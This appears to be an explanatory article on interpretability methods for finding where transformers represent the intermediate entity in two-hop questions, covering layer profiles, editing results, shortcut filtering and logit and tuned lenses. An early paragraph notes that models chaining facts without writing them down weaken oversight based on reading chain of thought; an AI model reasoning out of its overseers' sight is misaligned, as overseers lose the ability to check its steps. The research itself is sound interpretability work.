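# Finding where a transformer represents and moves the intermediate entity in a two-hop question

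## Two-hop questions and how a transformer processes them

A two-hop question depends on two facts, and the second is about the person or thing identified by the first. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) uses the unfinished sentence "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". A language model, a program that predicts how a text continues, should complete it with "Yoko Ono". A person would recall that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and then whom he married. Lennon's name isn't in the prompt, and a model that answers immediately doesn't write it. If the model's computation involves Lennon, he can be represented only in the numbers that the network computes between the prompt and the answer.

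Biran and colleagues write each fact as a triplet of an entity, a relation and a second entity:

- (e1, r1, e2) = (Imagine, performer, John Lennon)
- (e2, r2, e3) = (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono)

The two facts share e2, the bridge entity. The question contains e1, the source entity, and its answer is e3, the target entity. The first hop goes from Imagine to Lennon, and the second goes from Lennon to Ono. In the English question, "spouse" (r2) comes first, then "performer" (r1), then "Imagine" (e1), which is the reverse of the order in which one would use them.

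### Why researchers look inside the model

A model can also write out its steps before it answers, which researchers call chain of thought. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) connects the difference between written and unwritten reasoning to oversight. Anyone who supervises a model by reading its reasoning assumes that the model writes down the steps that matter, and that assumption is weaker if the model can chain facts without writing them down. Two-hop questions are about the smallest case on which to test it.

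Recent models answer such questions correctly some of the time. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked a range of models questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" and required an immediate answer. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% right, Claude Opus 4 31% and GPT-4 9.7%. The Gemini and Claude scores come from prompts padded with the numbers from 1 to 300, which give the model extra positions to compute on; without the padding, they fall to 46% and 17%. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's reasoning mode and acknowledges a small chance that some hidden reasoning went undetected. Guessing is a less likely explanation, because Greenblatt chose question templates on which always giving the most common answer would score under 5%. A score of 60% does not show whether the model represented Tesla's age at death,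 or at what point in its computation.

Models also fail on questions whose two halves they can answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured how often a model missed the combined question when it got both single hops right. Across four tasks, Meta's Llama 3 missed 72% of these questions at 1 billion parameters and 39% at 405 billion, with no improvement between the 70-billion model and the largest. A smaller test in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) suggests one possible cause. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, answered all 20 first hops and all 20 second hops but only 12 of the 20 combined questions. The models in that test typically went wrong by giving the bridge entity, for example "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country. This looks as if the model completed the first hop but not the second, but it could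 also come from a simple association between Hamlet and Denmark, and the wrong answer alone doesn't show which.

### Layers, positions and the residual stream

Current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; in Llama 3 8B, the last token of "Imagine" is "gine". Each token occupies one position, and the model turns it into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3 8B and 80 in Llama 3 70B. Every layer has two parts, an attention sublayer and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and each computes a new vector and adds it to the one already there. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, give the rule for a single position:

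x(l) = x(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here x(l) is the hidden state, the vector that the model holds for that position after layer l, while a(l) and m(l) are the outputs of the layer's attention and MLP sublayers. Substituting the rule into itself down to the input gives

x(l) = x(0) + a(1) + m(1) + … + a(l) + m(l)

so a hidden state is the token's starting vector plus everything that the sublayers have added since. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The equation leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling of the vector before each sublayer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, makes the same omission and describes it as an approximation that lets one treat the stream as additive. At the top of the stack the model multiplies the hidden state of the last position by an output matrix and converts the result into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

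Because each sublayer adds its output to the residual stream, whatever it writes stays there until a later sublayer cancels it. An MLP may write Lennon's identity at layer 6, for example, and leave it recoverable at layer 20. Finding it at layer 20 therefore doesn't show which layer wrote it, so studies often report the first layer at which an entity appears.

Attention is the only sublayer that moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that work in parallel. For a given position, each head compares a query vector, computed from that position's hidden state, with a key vector from every position it can draw on. It turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, uses them to average the value vectors from those positions, and adds the result to the stream at the receiving position. A causal mask gives every later position a weight of zero by setting its score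 to minus infinity, so a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The MLP passes the hidden state of one position through two matrices with a nonlinear function between them and writes the result back to the same position. In most models, it acts on the stream after that layer's attention has added its output. In GPT-J, an open 28-layer model that several two-hop studies use, the two sublayers run in parallel and the MLP works from x(l−1) alone.

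Under these rules, the hidden state at "spouse" in the Imagine prompt cannot contain information about the song at any layer, because the song comes later. The earliest position where the model could work out the bridge entity is the last token of "Imagine", the first-hop position. The model predicts its answer from "is", the last position, so any information about the song that it uses must reach "is" from the title through attention.

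The information that moves from "Imagine" to "is" might be Lennon's identity. It might instead be only the title, in which case the model would have to carry out both hops at "is". It could also be the finished answer, Yoko Ono, since "the spouse of the performer of" precedes "Imagine", so the model has all the words it needs to complete both hops there. Geva and colleagues found that for single facts, early MLPs enrich the subject's representation, the relation reaches the last position, and attention heads there extract the answer. The model need not repeat this process for each hop of a two-hop prompt.

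### The order of the layers

For each token it produces, a transformer runs through its layers once, from first to last, so a result that appears in layer 20 cannot go back to layer 10. Balesni and colleagues conclude that a model can chain two stored facts in one pass only if it stores the first in an earlier layer than the second. They add that if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of all pairs would be in the right order, or more if the model keeps several copies of some facts. Biran and colleagues report a pathway that fits this constraint, with the first hop in early layers and the second in later ones.

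Balesni and colleagues then tried to impose the order. They taught Llama 3 8B invented facts about fictional people, confining the training on first-hop facts to layers 0 to 12 and on second-hop facts to layers 12 to 24. The model still failed to combine them, and its error on the two-hop questions stayed close to chance. The right order may therefore be necessary, but it was not enough in this setting. Using only invented facts may have contributed to the failure, since the same study found that models can combine one invented fact with one learned in ordinary pretraining. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose another obstacle, based on a small transformer they trained from scratch. In their account, the lower layers form the bridge entity correctly, but the upper layers learn to take a second hop from that hidden state only with facts that served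 as second hops in the two-hop training questions. The model failed to combine two facts when the second had appeared in training only on its own.

The order of the layers also matters for knowledge editing, which changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a factual question. In *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model edited to name Hartford as the capital of Spain. The model answers Hartford when asked directly, but it still answers Madrid when asked for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship. They argue that the edit changes shallow layers, while the second hop retrieves the fact from deeper layers that still hold the old version.

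In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) used ROME, a method that rewrites the MLP of one layer, to insert a fact into GPT-J at different layers. They then asked the model two-hop questions that needed the new fact and a reworded direct question about it.

| Edited layer | New fact is first hop: two-hop accuracy | New fact is first hop: reworded direct question | New fact is second hop: two-hop accuracy | New fact is second hop: reworded direct question |
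|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 92.5% | 3.9% | 79.7% |
| 10 | 22.5% | 89.6% | 6.7% | 72.1% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 72.5% | 8.9% | 52.6% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 31.7% | 10.0% | 28.1% |

A first-hop fact works best when written into an early layer, and a second-hop fact when written into a late one. The second-hop trend is stronger evidence that the model processes the hops in order through its layers, because second-hop accuracy rises with depth even as accuracy on the reworded direct question falls. Even so, 10% is a poor score. Much of the fall in first-hop accuracy could come from deep edits working less well when a question is reworded. The same fact may be the first hop in one question and the second in another, so He and colleagues also wrote it into six layers at once. Accuracy averaged over both kinds of question rose from 16.1% with layer 5 alone to 31.6%, but the model's ordinary text became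 much less fluent. *CaKE* (2025) reports a consistent result for WISE, a method that edits later layers and does worse on first-hop facts than on second-hop ones.

### Decodable, moved and used

A claim to have localised the bridge entity can mean any of three things, and each calls for its own kind of test.

- The entity is *decodable* at a layer and position if a stated method recovers it from the hidden state there; researchers test this by projecting the state onto the model's vocabulary, by inserting it into a second prompt, or by training a small classifier (a probe) on it.
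- The model has *moved* the entity if attention carried information about it from one position to another; researchers test this by blocking attention between the two positions at chosen layers and measuring the change in the answer.
- The model *uses* the entity if its answer depends on it; researchers test this by replacing the hidden state, for instance with one that encodes a different performer, and checking whether the answer changes to match.

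A probe can decode information that the model does not use. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, trained probes on Pythia, a family of open models with published training checkpoints, and could read simple task variables almost perfectly from the earliest checkpoint tested. But in 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, pushing the hidden state along the probe's direction affected the answer no more than a random push did. The tasks were not two-hop questions, and a model might use a variable along a different direction from the one a probe finds. The result is therefore stronger evidence against inferring use from decodability than it is evidence that the models did not use the variables. In a related test described in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing features that both the probe and the model's output depended on flipped the output far more often than removing features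 that only the probe relied on.

A model can also answer a two-hop question without a decodable trace of the intermediate entity. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that Llama 3 3B can do this when asked for the birth year of a film's director, but shows a clear trace of the English antonym when it translates a word's antonym into Spanish. In the film case, the model may compute the birth year directly, or it may represent the director in a form that the decoding method doesn't detect. A second decoding method gave similar results, which supports the first explanation but doesn't prove it.

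Geva and colleagues distinguish their attention-blocking test, which shows where critical information propagates, from methods that restore hidden states in a damaged run, which show where that information is located. If blocking "is" from attending to "Imagine" at certain layers ruins the answer, then necessary information moved from "Imagine" to "is" at those layers, but the test cannot show whether that information represented Lennon, only the title, or Yoko Ono.

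Researchers usually repeat a measurement at every layer and plot the results as a layer profile. Zhang, Li and colleagues did this for the last position in GPT-J. When they projected each hidden state onto the vocabulary, the bridge entity peaked at layers 15 to 17 and the target entity at layers 21 to 24. They also changed the hidden state at each layer to suppress the bridge entity's tokens and measured how much the answer's probability fell. The drop was clear at layers 17 to 19, and suppressing an unrelated token had no significant effect at any layer. The two profiles nearly coincide, which is better evidence than either alone because the first shows where the bridge entity can be decoded and the second shows where the model uses it.

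The height of a peak in a profile can be misleading. Zhang, Li and colleagues rescaled each probability by subtracting its lowest value across the layers and dividing by its range, so an entity whose probability never exceeds 0.001 can peak as high as one that reaches 0.9. Their decoding curves therefore show the order of the peaks but not their strength. Layer numbers are not comparable between models either, since layer 20 is about 70% of the way up GPT-J but a quarter of the way up Llama 3 70B. Most profiles also average over many questions that may have little in common. Khandelwal and Pavlick scored each question from 0 to 1 by how prominently an intermediate result showed up at any layer, and 82% of the questions scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. A moderate bump in the average curve can therefore come from mixing questions that have a strong trace of the bridge entity with questions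 that have almost none.

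## Choosing questions that the model answers through the bridge entity

A layer profile can locate the bridge entity only if the model used that entity to reach the answer. The model might complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono" in an easier way. It might guess a famous spouse, or it might connect the song title to Ono without involving Lennon because the two names appeared together so often in its training data. Suppose a decoding method detects the bridge entity in 70% of the questions that a model answers through it, and in none of the rest. If the model answers only 40% of the questions that way, the average profile cannot rise above 28%. Guesses can also have a different layer profile from recalled facts, so mixing the two may obscure a peak's location as well as its height. Researchers therefore sort their questions before they look at any hidden states.

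### The Wikidata questions and the two shortened prompts

Biran and colleagues built their questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They first sampled bridge entities that have many Wikidata statements. They then used a fixed list of relations to pair a fact that ends in the bridge entity with one that starts from it, and turned each pair into an unfinished sentence using hand-written templates. This gave 82,020 questions. Starting from well-documented entities makes it more likely that a model has learned both facts, and probably also that the source and the target appear together in its training data.

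To detect shortcuts, they gave each model two shortened versions of every question:

- "The spouse of the performer is" leaves out the source entity. If the model still answers Yoko Ono, she is a popular guess and the song made no difference.
- "The spouse of Imagine is" leaves out the first relation. If the model still answers Yoko Ono, a direct association between the song and Ono may be enough.

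They dropped a question if the model produced the target entity for either version. For LLaMA 2 7B, this removed 11,395 questions (14%) and left 70,625. Each of the six models has its own filtered set, so the profiles of two models are not averages over exactly the same questions.

The large number of questions left after filtering is weak evidence of the model's ability, because a model with no information about a song will also fail both shortened prompts. Biran and colleagues therefore selected two subsets based on what the model could answer.

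| Requirement | Correct subset | Incorrect subset |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hop question | Right | Wrong |
| First hop alone | Right | Right |
| Second hop alone | Not required | Right |
| Most questions per type of bridge entity | 100 | 50 |
| Questions for LLaMA 2 7B | 388 | 351 |

The 388 and 351 are sample sizes, so dividing 388 by 70,625 doesn't give the model's accuracy. The limits per type are meant to keep common types of bridge entity from dominating the average, but they only partly succeed. LLaMA 3 70B's incorrect subset has 595 questions, with at most 50 per type, so it must cover at least twelve types. In LLaMA 2 7B's correct subset of 388, at most three types can have reached the limit of 100, but those three could supply 300 of the questions.

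The subsets also have different requirements. In the incorrect subset, the model must know whom John Lennon married, since otherwise its failure on the full question would be unsurprising. The correct subset doesn't require this, so a question stays in it even if the model answers "Yoko Ono" to the two-hop question but fails on "The spouse of John Lennon is". In that case, the model may well have reached the two-hop answer another way.

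In *Bridge Routing Heads*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026) closed this gap. They rebuilt the set in five languages, again with 82,020 items, and kept an item only if the model answered both single hops correctly in the language under study and failed both shortened prompts in all five. For Llama 3.1 70B in English, 10,059 items remained, and the model answered 3,538 of them correctly, or 35%. This percentage is a success rate, unlike the 388 above. About seven in eight items failed the combined conditions on knowledge and shortcuts, so a researcher may have to discard most candidate questions.

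### Shortcuts that the filter cannot catch

Each shortened prompt tests whether the model still gives the answer when one part of the question is removed, so the filter misses shortcuts that need the whole question. For example, the answer to "Mozart's mother's spouse" is Leopold Mozart, Mozart's father, and a model could treat "mother's spouse" as "father" and never retrieve the mother. The filter would probably keep this question, because without the first relation it becomes "Mozart's spouse", which leads to Constanze, and without the name nothing points to Leopold. Biran and colleagues acknowledge that a model could treat a two-hop question as a single relation in this way.

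Training text that already combines the two facts causes a similar problem. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, object that the filter does not control for what the training text contained, so a model might answer correctly because it memorised both facts together. To test how much such exposure matters, they trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For some of these people, the training text also contained two-hop statements, such as the birthday of someone's friend. With the most effective mixture of added text, the model correctly answered 76% of two-hop questions about these people and 1% of those about everyone else, although it knew the single facts about both groups fairly well.

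Karmim and colleagues used small models and invented biographies, and they leave open whether related facts in ordinary documents have the same effect. Their result is also in some tension with that of Balesni and colleagues, whose larger models could combine an invented fact with a real one. Both results suggest that a correct answer is much easier to interpret if one knows what the model has read. Researchers can control this by inventing the source entity. If they teach the model that a fictional person has some connection to a real entity and then ask for a fact about that entity, pretraining cannot have linked the fictional person to the answer. However, they must fine-tune the model first, so they inspect a slightly different model from the original.

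The filter's threshold is coarse as well, because Biran and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable next token. If the model completes "The spouse of Imagine is" with Ono at a probability of 30% and another name at 35%, the question passes despite the strong direct association. The filter can also be too strict. A model might read "the spouse of Imagine" as a careless reference to the singer's wife, infer Lennon and answer through him. The filter would then remove the question even though the model had used the bridge entity.

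A model can pass every test of knowledge on a question and still show no trace of the bridge entity, as with the film questions of Khandelwal and Pavlick. To predict which kinds of question behave like this, they used 100 examples from each task to fit a translation from the source entity's input vector to the answer's output vector, then tested it on the remaining examples. In Llama 3 3B, tasks for which the translation worked well tended to show a weaker trace of the bridge entity (r² = 0.65 across tasks). A researcher can run this check before any layer analysis, and a good fit suggests that the model may go straight from the source entity to the answer. Accuracy predicted the strength of the trace much less well (r² = 0.22), so selecting questions that the model gets right does little to select those that it answers through the bridge entity.

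### How often models combine facts without writing them down

SOCRATES, a test set from November 2024, goes further than the two shortened prompts. It excludes questions whose source and target entities might have appeared together in training text, and cases where a model could guess the answer. One of its questions is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born; the bridge entity is 1984. A model's score is the percentage of two-hop questions it answers correctly, among those where it gets both single facts right. Of the 41 models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 8.4% and GPT-4o scored 7.6%.

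Within those totals, the two models scored 82.6% and 84.5% when the bridge entity was a country, but only 6.7% and 5.7% when it was a year. Country questions made up at most about a tenth of the questions counted, because a larger share would by itself have raised the overall score above 8.4%. A layer profile averaged over such a set will mostly reflect how the model handles years. Questions with country bridges supply far more correct answers to study, but lucky guesses are also more likely because there are few countries.

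Newer models do better, at least on two hops. Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% in Greenblatt's test, on questions that include numerical bridges such as Tesla's age at death. The SOCRATES scores suggest that models from 2024 would have done far worse, although the two tests use different questions. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested the open models DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron with their reasoning modes switched off. The questions chain up to six Wikidata facts, and each model is scored only on chains for which it can recall every fact. To limit shortcuts, Detkov and colleagues removed chains in which two non-adjacent entities have a direct link in Wikidata, and chains in which an entity's name contains the name of a later one. The second rule matters because a name in the question can reveal the answer, as in a chain in Khandelwal and Pavlick's data that runs from the Toyota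 Alphard to Toyota, the company, to Toyota, the city.

The three models answered 37% to 64% of two-hop questions from memory, but at most 12% of four-hop questions. When the prompt stated the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 decoy chains, all three answered every two-hop question and at least 94% of three-hop ones. The models therefore struggle mainly when they must both retrieve the facts from their weights and combine them. A profile measured with the facts in the prompt would describe a different, easier task.

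Smaller models do poorly even on that task. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test whose prompt gives three people's birth years and, for each of them, names another person born in the same year. The model must then give the birth year of one of these other people. Guessing scores 33.3%. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, scored about 50%, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text accompanied the facts. Most layer-by-layer studies use open models of about this size, which is one reason their sets of correctly answered questions are small.

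For longer chains, many researchers use MQuAKE, a set originally built to test knowledge editing. It has questions of two, three and four hops, several wordings of each, and a record of every intermediate fact. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, sorted its questions into Correct (the model answers the full question and every single hop), Incorrect (it fails only the full question) and Missing (it fails the full question and at least one single hop). For GPT-J the three groups contain 408, 842 and 1,627 questions, and for Llama 3 8B they contain 1,214, 1,294 and 920. Adding the first two groups gives the questions for which a model knows every fact, and hence a success rate for each length:

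| Hops | GPT-J: all facts known | GPT-J: full question right | Llama 3 8B: all facts known | Llama 3 8B: full question right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 531 | 233 (44%) | 1,029 | 609 (59%) |
| 3 | 499 | 133 (27%) | 807 | 330 (41%) |
| 4 | 220 | 42 (19%) | 672 | 275 (41%) |

Llama 3 8B's score of 41% on the four-hop questions is suspiciously high, since the far larger models in the test by Detkov and colleagues answer at most 12% of questions of that length. Different relations and prompts may explain part of the difference. Shortcuts are another likely cause, because the three groups depend only on whether the model answers the full question and the single hops, so they can include questions whose first entity and answer are directly associated. The scheme also has no group for questions that a model answers correctly while failing one of the single hops, which would be the clearest sign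 of a shortcut.

Wording also affects which questions qualify. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested Llama-3.2-1B on 20 two-hop chains. The model answered 12 correctly in one wording and 11 in another, but only 10 met the stricter condition of being right in both wordings and on both single hops. A researcher who tests only one wording will include some questions that the model answers unreliably.

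### Word order and the positions to inspect

Even with a question that passes all these checks, a researcher can draw the wrong conclusion by looking for the bridge entity at the wrong token. The representation at each token depends only on that token and earlier ones, so word order determines the earliest position where a model can work out what the question asks for.

| Prompt | Relations before the name | Earliest position for the bridge entity | Earliest position for the target entity |
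|---|---|---|---|
| The spouse of the performer of Imagine is | Both | Imagine | Imagine |
| The performer of Imagine is married to | First only | Imagine | married |
| The spouse of Mozart's mother is | Second only | mother | mother |
| Mozart's mother's spouse is | Neither | mother | spouse |

In the first prompt, both hops could take place at "Imagine". In the last prompt, the model processes "Mozart" before any token indicates that the question is about his mother. Her name might still be decodable at "Mozart", since early layers add many attributes of a subject to its hidden state, but it would be one of many facts about Mozart rather than a response to the question. The model first has both "Mozart" and the first relation at the token "mother".

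Biran and colleagues inspect the last token of the source entity, which in their templates is also the last token of the phrase that describes the bridge entity. These positions differ in "Mozart's mother's spouse", where the source entity is "Mozart" but the phrase is "Mozart's mother", so inspecting the last token of the source entity would be too early. The last token of the phrase, the first-hop position, is the safer choice because it marks the end of the phrase whatever the word order. The same applies to other languages. Kim and colleagues give a Korean question about the capital of the tennis player Rod Laver's country, in which his name comes first, then "nationality" and then "capital". The model can work out Australia in response to the question only from "nationality" onwards.

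Word order can also help distinguish two-hop reasoning from a direct association. In "The performer of Imagine is married to", unlike in the first prompt, the model can't complete both hops at "Imagine", because the title comes before any mention of marriage. If Ono were decodable there, it would have to be because of a direct association between her and the song.

A model may start the chain later than the earliest position where it could. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports on models that answer questions with up to four relations ahead of the name, such as "the instructor of the teacher of" someone. All the relations are available at the name, so the model could start the chain there. But trained classifiers consistently recovered the entities from all four hops only at the final space before the answer, and did poorly at the other positions. Inspecting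 only the name would have missed nearly all of the computation. Every analysis should therefore include the last position. If the prompt ends in a question mark and "Answer:", the analysis should also include the tokens between the name and the last position, where the model has all the information it needs but does not yet have to answer.

It is less clear how much word order changes the layers involved, as opposed to the positions, and the evidence comes from prompts about single facts. *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024) compared prompts that name the subject first with prompts that name the relation first. In both cases, the relation influenced the last position before the subject did. These stages were distinct when the subject came first, but the gap was much less obvious when the relation did. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed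 and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) found no strong trend, except that word order affected how late retrieval finished in LLaMA but not in Qwen. Few of its prompts put the entity first. It is therefore better to compute a separate profile for each word order than to average prompts such as "the spouse of the performer of Imagine" and "Mozart's mother's spouse" together.

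## Projecting hidden states onto the vocabulary

The simplest way to look for the bridge entity at a given position is to take the hidden state there after some layer and turn it into words with the procedure the model uses on its final hidden state. This is a vocabulary projection. Most researchers call it the logit lens, because logits are the scores a model gives to tokens before it converts them into probabilities. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) recount in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the projections from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, moved fairly steadily towards the final answer from one layer to the next.

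### The procedure

For the hidden state x(l) after layer l, the projection is

p(l) = softmax(LN(x(l)) · W)

LN is the model's final layer norm, which rescales the state to a standard size. W is the output matrix, which holds one output vector for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the state by W gives each token a logit, which is large when the state is long and points the same way as the token's output vector. Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, so the outputs are positive and sum to one. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) uses the same formula.

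Suppose a model's hidden states have two coordinates and its vocabulary has four words, with output vectors (2, 0) for "Lennon", (0, 2) for "Ono", (1, 1) for "Beatles" and (−1, 0) for "the". If we leave out the layer norm, the state (1.5, 0.5) gives "Lennon" a logit of 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 3. "Beatles" gets 2, "Ono" 1 and "the" −1.5. After softmax, "Lennon" has a probability of 66%, "Beatles" 24%, "Ono" 9% and "the" under 1%.

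Omitting the layer norm can make a longer vector look like stronger evidence of the entity. For example, the state (3, 1) points in the same direction as (1.5, 0.5) but is twice as long, and without the norm it gives Lennon 87%.

### Which score, and of which vector

Studies report the result in several ways, and the choice affects the shape of a layer profile. A probability is easy to understand, but at most layers it is close to zero for any given name. A log probability makes small values visible, since a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as a rise from 10% to 100%. A rank gives the token's place in the vocabulary but doesn't show how much probability the token received. Top-k accuracy is the share of questions in which the token is among the k most probable. Rank and top-k accuracy depend on the size of the vocabulary. If tokens were ranked at random, a given token would be in the top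 ten about one time in 5,000 with GPT-2's 50,000 tokens, and one time in 25,000 with the 250,000 of BLOOM, a multilingual model. Another score, the attributes rate, measures how many of the top words are known attributes of the subject.

A researcher can also project what a single sublayer adds to the stream to help find where the model wrote the entity. Suppose the toy state was (0.5, 0.5) before an MLP added (1, 0). The earlier state gives Lennon, Ono and Beatles 31% each, and the update alone gives Lennon 64%, so this MLP favoured Lennon over the others.

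Updates are harder to interpret than full states. Applying the layer norm directly to an update scales small and large updates to the same size, so the projected words can look convincing even when the sublayer barely changed the residual stream. An update can also make a word less likely. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes attention heads in a name-completion task that suppress the correct name while other heads promote it.

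### Rotated states and the tuned lens

The projection works on an intermediate state only if directions in that state have the same meanings as they do in the last layer. According to the survey, this is often true of the residual stream because each layer adds to it, but it holds less reliably for the outputs of sublayers and for models whose representations rotate substantially from layer to layer.

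The toy model shows what a rotation does. Turning (1.5, 0.5) by 90 degrees gives (−0.5, 1.5), which projects quite differently:

| Word | Output vector | Logit from (1.5, 0.5) | Probability | Logit from (−0.5, 1.5) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lennon | (2, 0) | 3 | 66.0% | −1 | 1.5% |
| Ono | (0, 2) | 1 | 8.9% | 3 | 80.9% |
| Beatles | (1, 1) | 2 | 24.3% | 1 | 11.0% |
| the | (−1, 0) | −1.5 | 0.7% | 0.5 | 6.6% |

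Rotating the state moves Lennon from first place to last but loses no information, because reversing the rotation restores the original state exactly. A researcher who projected only the rotated state would conclude that the layer had no trace of the bridge entity, and might also conclude from Ono's 81% that the model had already found the answer.

Early and middle layers can therefore look empty either because the model hasn't computed anything about Lennon yet or because it represents him in directions that the output matrix doesn't share. Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo 2.7B. For BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction was often the input token in more than half of the layers. On the Imagine prompt, the lens would then show a piece of the song title at the first-hop position, whatever the model had computed about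 the performer.

The tuned lens is their correction. They start from the fact that the model's real output depends on the hidden state plus everything that the later layers add to it. The logit lens sets those later additions to zero. If the later layers add roughly the same vector to every state, this is a bad guess. In the toy model, a state of (−0.5, 0.5) gives Lennon only 6%, but if later layers always add (2, 0), it is on its way to (1.5, 0.5) and 66%. Adding a learned offset b fixes this, and multiplying by a learned matrix A can undo a rotation or a stretch:

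tuned(l) = softmax(LN(A · x(l) + b) · W)

Each layer has its own A and b. To find them, the researcher runs ordinary text through the model and, without changing the model's weights, adjusts A and b until the lens's probabilities match the model's final probabilities as closely as possible. The software's documentation, *Tuned Lens*, gives the same reason for the correction, that representations may rotate, shift or stretch between layers. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) reports that, in a transformer designed to have interpretable units, a tuned lens made the computation behind a completion visible several layers earlier than the logit lens did.

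The tuned lens is also much less biased towards particular words than the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues averaged the logit lens's probabilities over a large body of text and compared them with the averages of the model's final output. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by only 0.0068 bits. So if the logit lens gives "John" a high score at layer 12, it may do so at that layer for every prompt.

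A tuned lens takes some work to train, but researchers can often reuse one. Lenses trained on one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers with a modest loss of accuracy. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. Two-hop studies that fine-tune a model on invented entities may therefore be able to reuse the original model's lens.

### What a trained lens can add or hide

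A lens with trained parameters might supply information that the hidden state lacks. Give the toy states a third coordinate that stands for the title "Imagine" and that no output vector uses. The state (0, 0, 1) then holds the title and nothing about the performer, and the logit lens gives all four words 25%. If Lennon's name often followed this title in the training text, the matrix A might learn to add 1.5 times the third coordinate to the first. The tuned lens would then give Lennon 78%, although the model had not yet retrieved the performer.

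Belrose and colleagues argue that their training method discourages this. They train the lens to match the model's own final output rather than the correct answers, so training doesn't reward it for learning anything the model hasn't learned. They also report that the directions the lens relies on most tend to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output. This protects well against a lens that adds facts the model hasn't learned, but less well against one that performs a step before the model does. If the model looks up Lennon at layer 15, a lens at layer 5 matches the final output better by making the same association itself, as far as a matrix can. That error matters a great deal when studying where the first hop happens, because an earlier reading from the tuned lens, such as Oskin's, could mean either that the lens corrected a rotation or that it made the lookup before the model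 did.

A tuned lens can also miss a bridge entity because of its training target. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the model's final output at the end of the title predicts the next word, which is probably "is". Lennon's name helps little with this, so a lens trained to reproduce that prediction may discard information about him. It therefore makes sense to compute both lenses and examine any layer where they disagree.

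### Entity recall in 45,595 two-hop prompts

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (February 2024), Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues used the logit lens to study two-hop questions. Their data set, TwoHopFact, has 45,595 prompts of 52 types, all built from Wikidata. One type asks for the mother of a song's singer, as in "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder and the answer is Lula. They tested LLaMA 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

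Their entity recall score is the log probability that the logit lens gives to the first token of the bridge entity's name, at the last token of the phrase that describes the entity:

EntRec(l) = log p(l)[first token of e2]

The score alone is weak evidence, since a layer may give "Stevie" a high score in any prompt. So Yang and colleagues compared each prompt with an altered version whose description no longer fits the bridge entity. In one test they changed the source entity, for instance from "Superstition" to "Thriller", and in the other they changed only the relation, for instance from "the singer of" to "a plagiarist of". They then counted how often the original prompt had the higher score. If the description made no difference, this would happen about half the time. Any fixed preference for "Stevie" largely cancels out, because both scores are for the same token at the same layer.

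For the second hop, they tested whether stronger recall of the bridge entity brings the model's answer closer to what it says when the prompt names the entity. The test has three steps:

1. Run the two-hop prompt and the direct prompt "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", and measure how similar the two output distributions are. The similarity, which they call the consistency score, is the negative average of the cross-entropy taken in each direction.
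2. At one layer, move the hidden state at the end of the description a very small distance in the direction that raises the entity recall score fastest.
3. Check whether the consistency score rises or falls.

Here too, chance is 50%, and a model with random weights scored about that. The results at the best layer for each model were:

| Measure | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop: recall higher than with another source entity | 71% | 72% | 78% |
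| First hop: recall higher than with another relation | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop: more recall raises consistency | 64% | 65% | 61% |
| Types of prompt above 80%, first hop, other source entity (of 52) | 18 | 25 | 34 |
| Types of prompt above 80%, first hop, other relation (of 52) | 21 | 27 | 38 |
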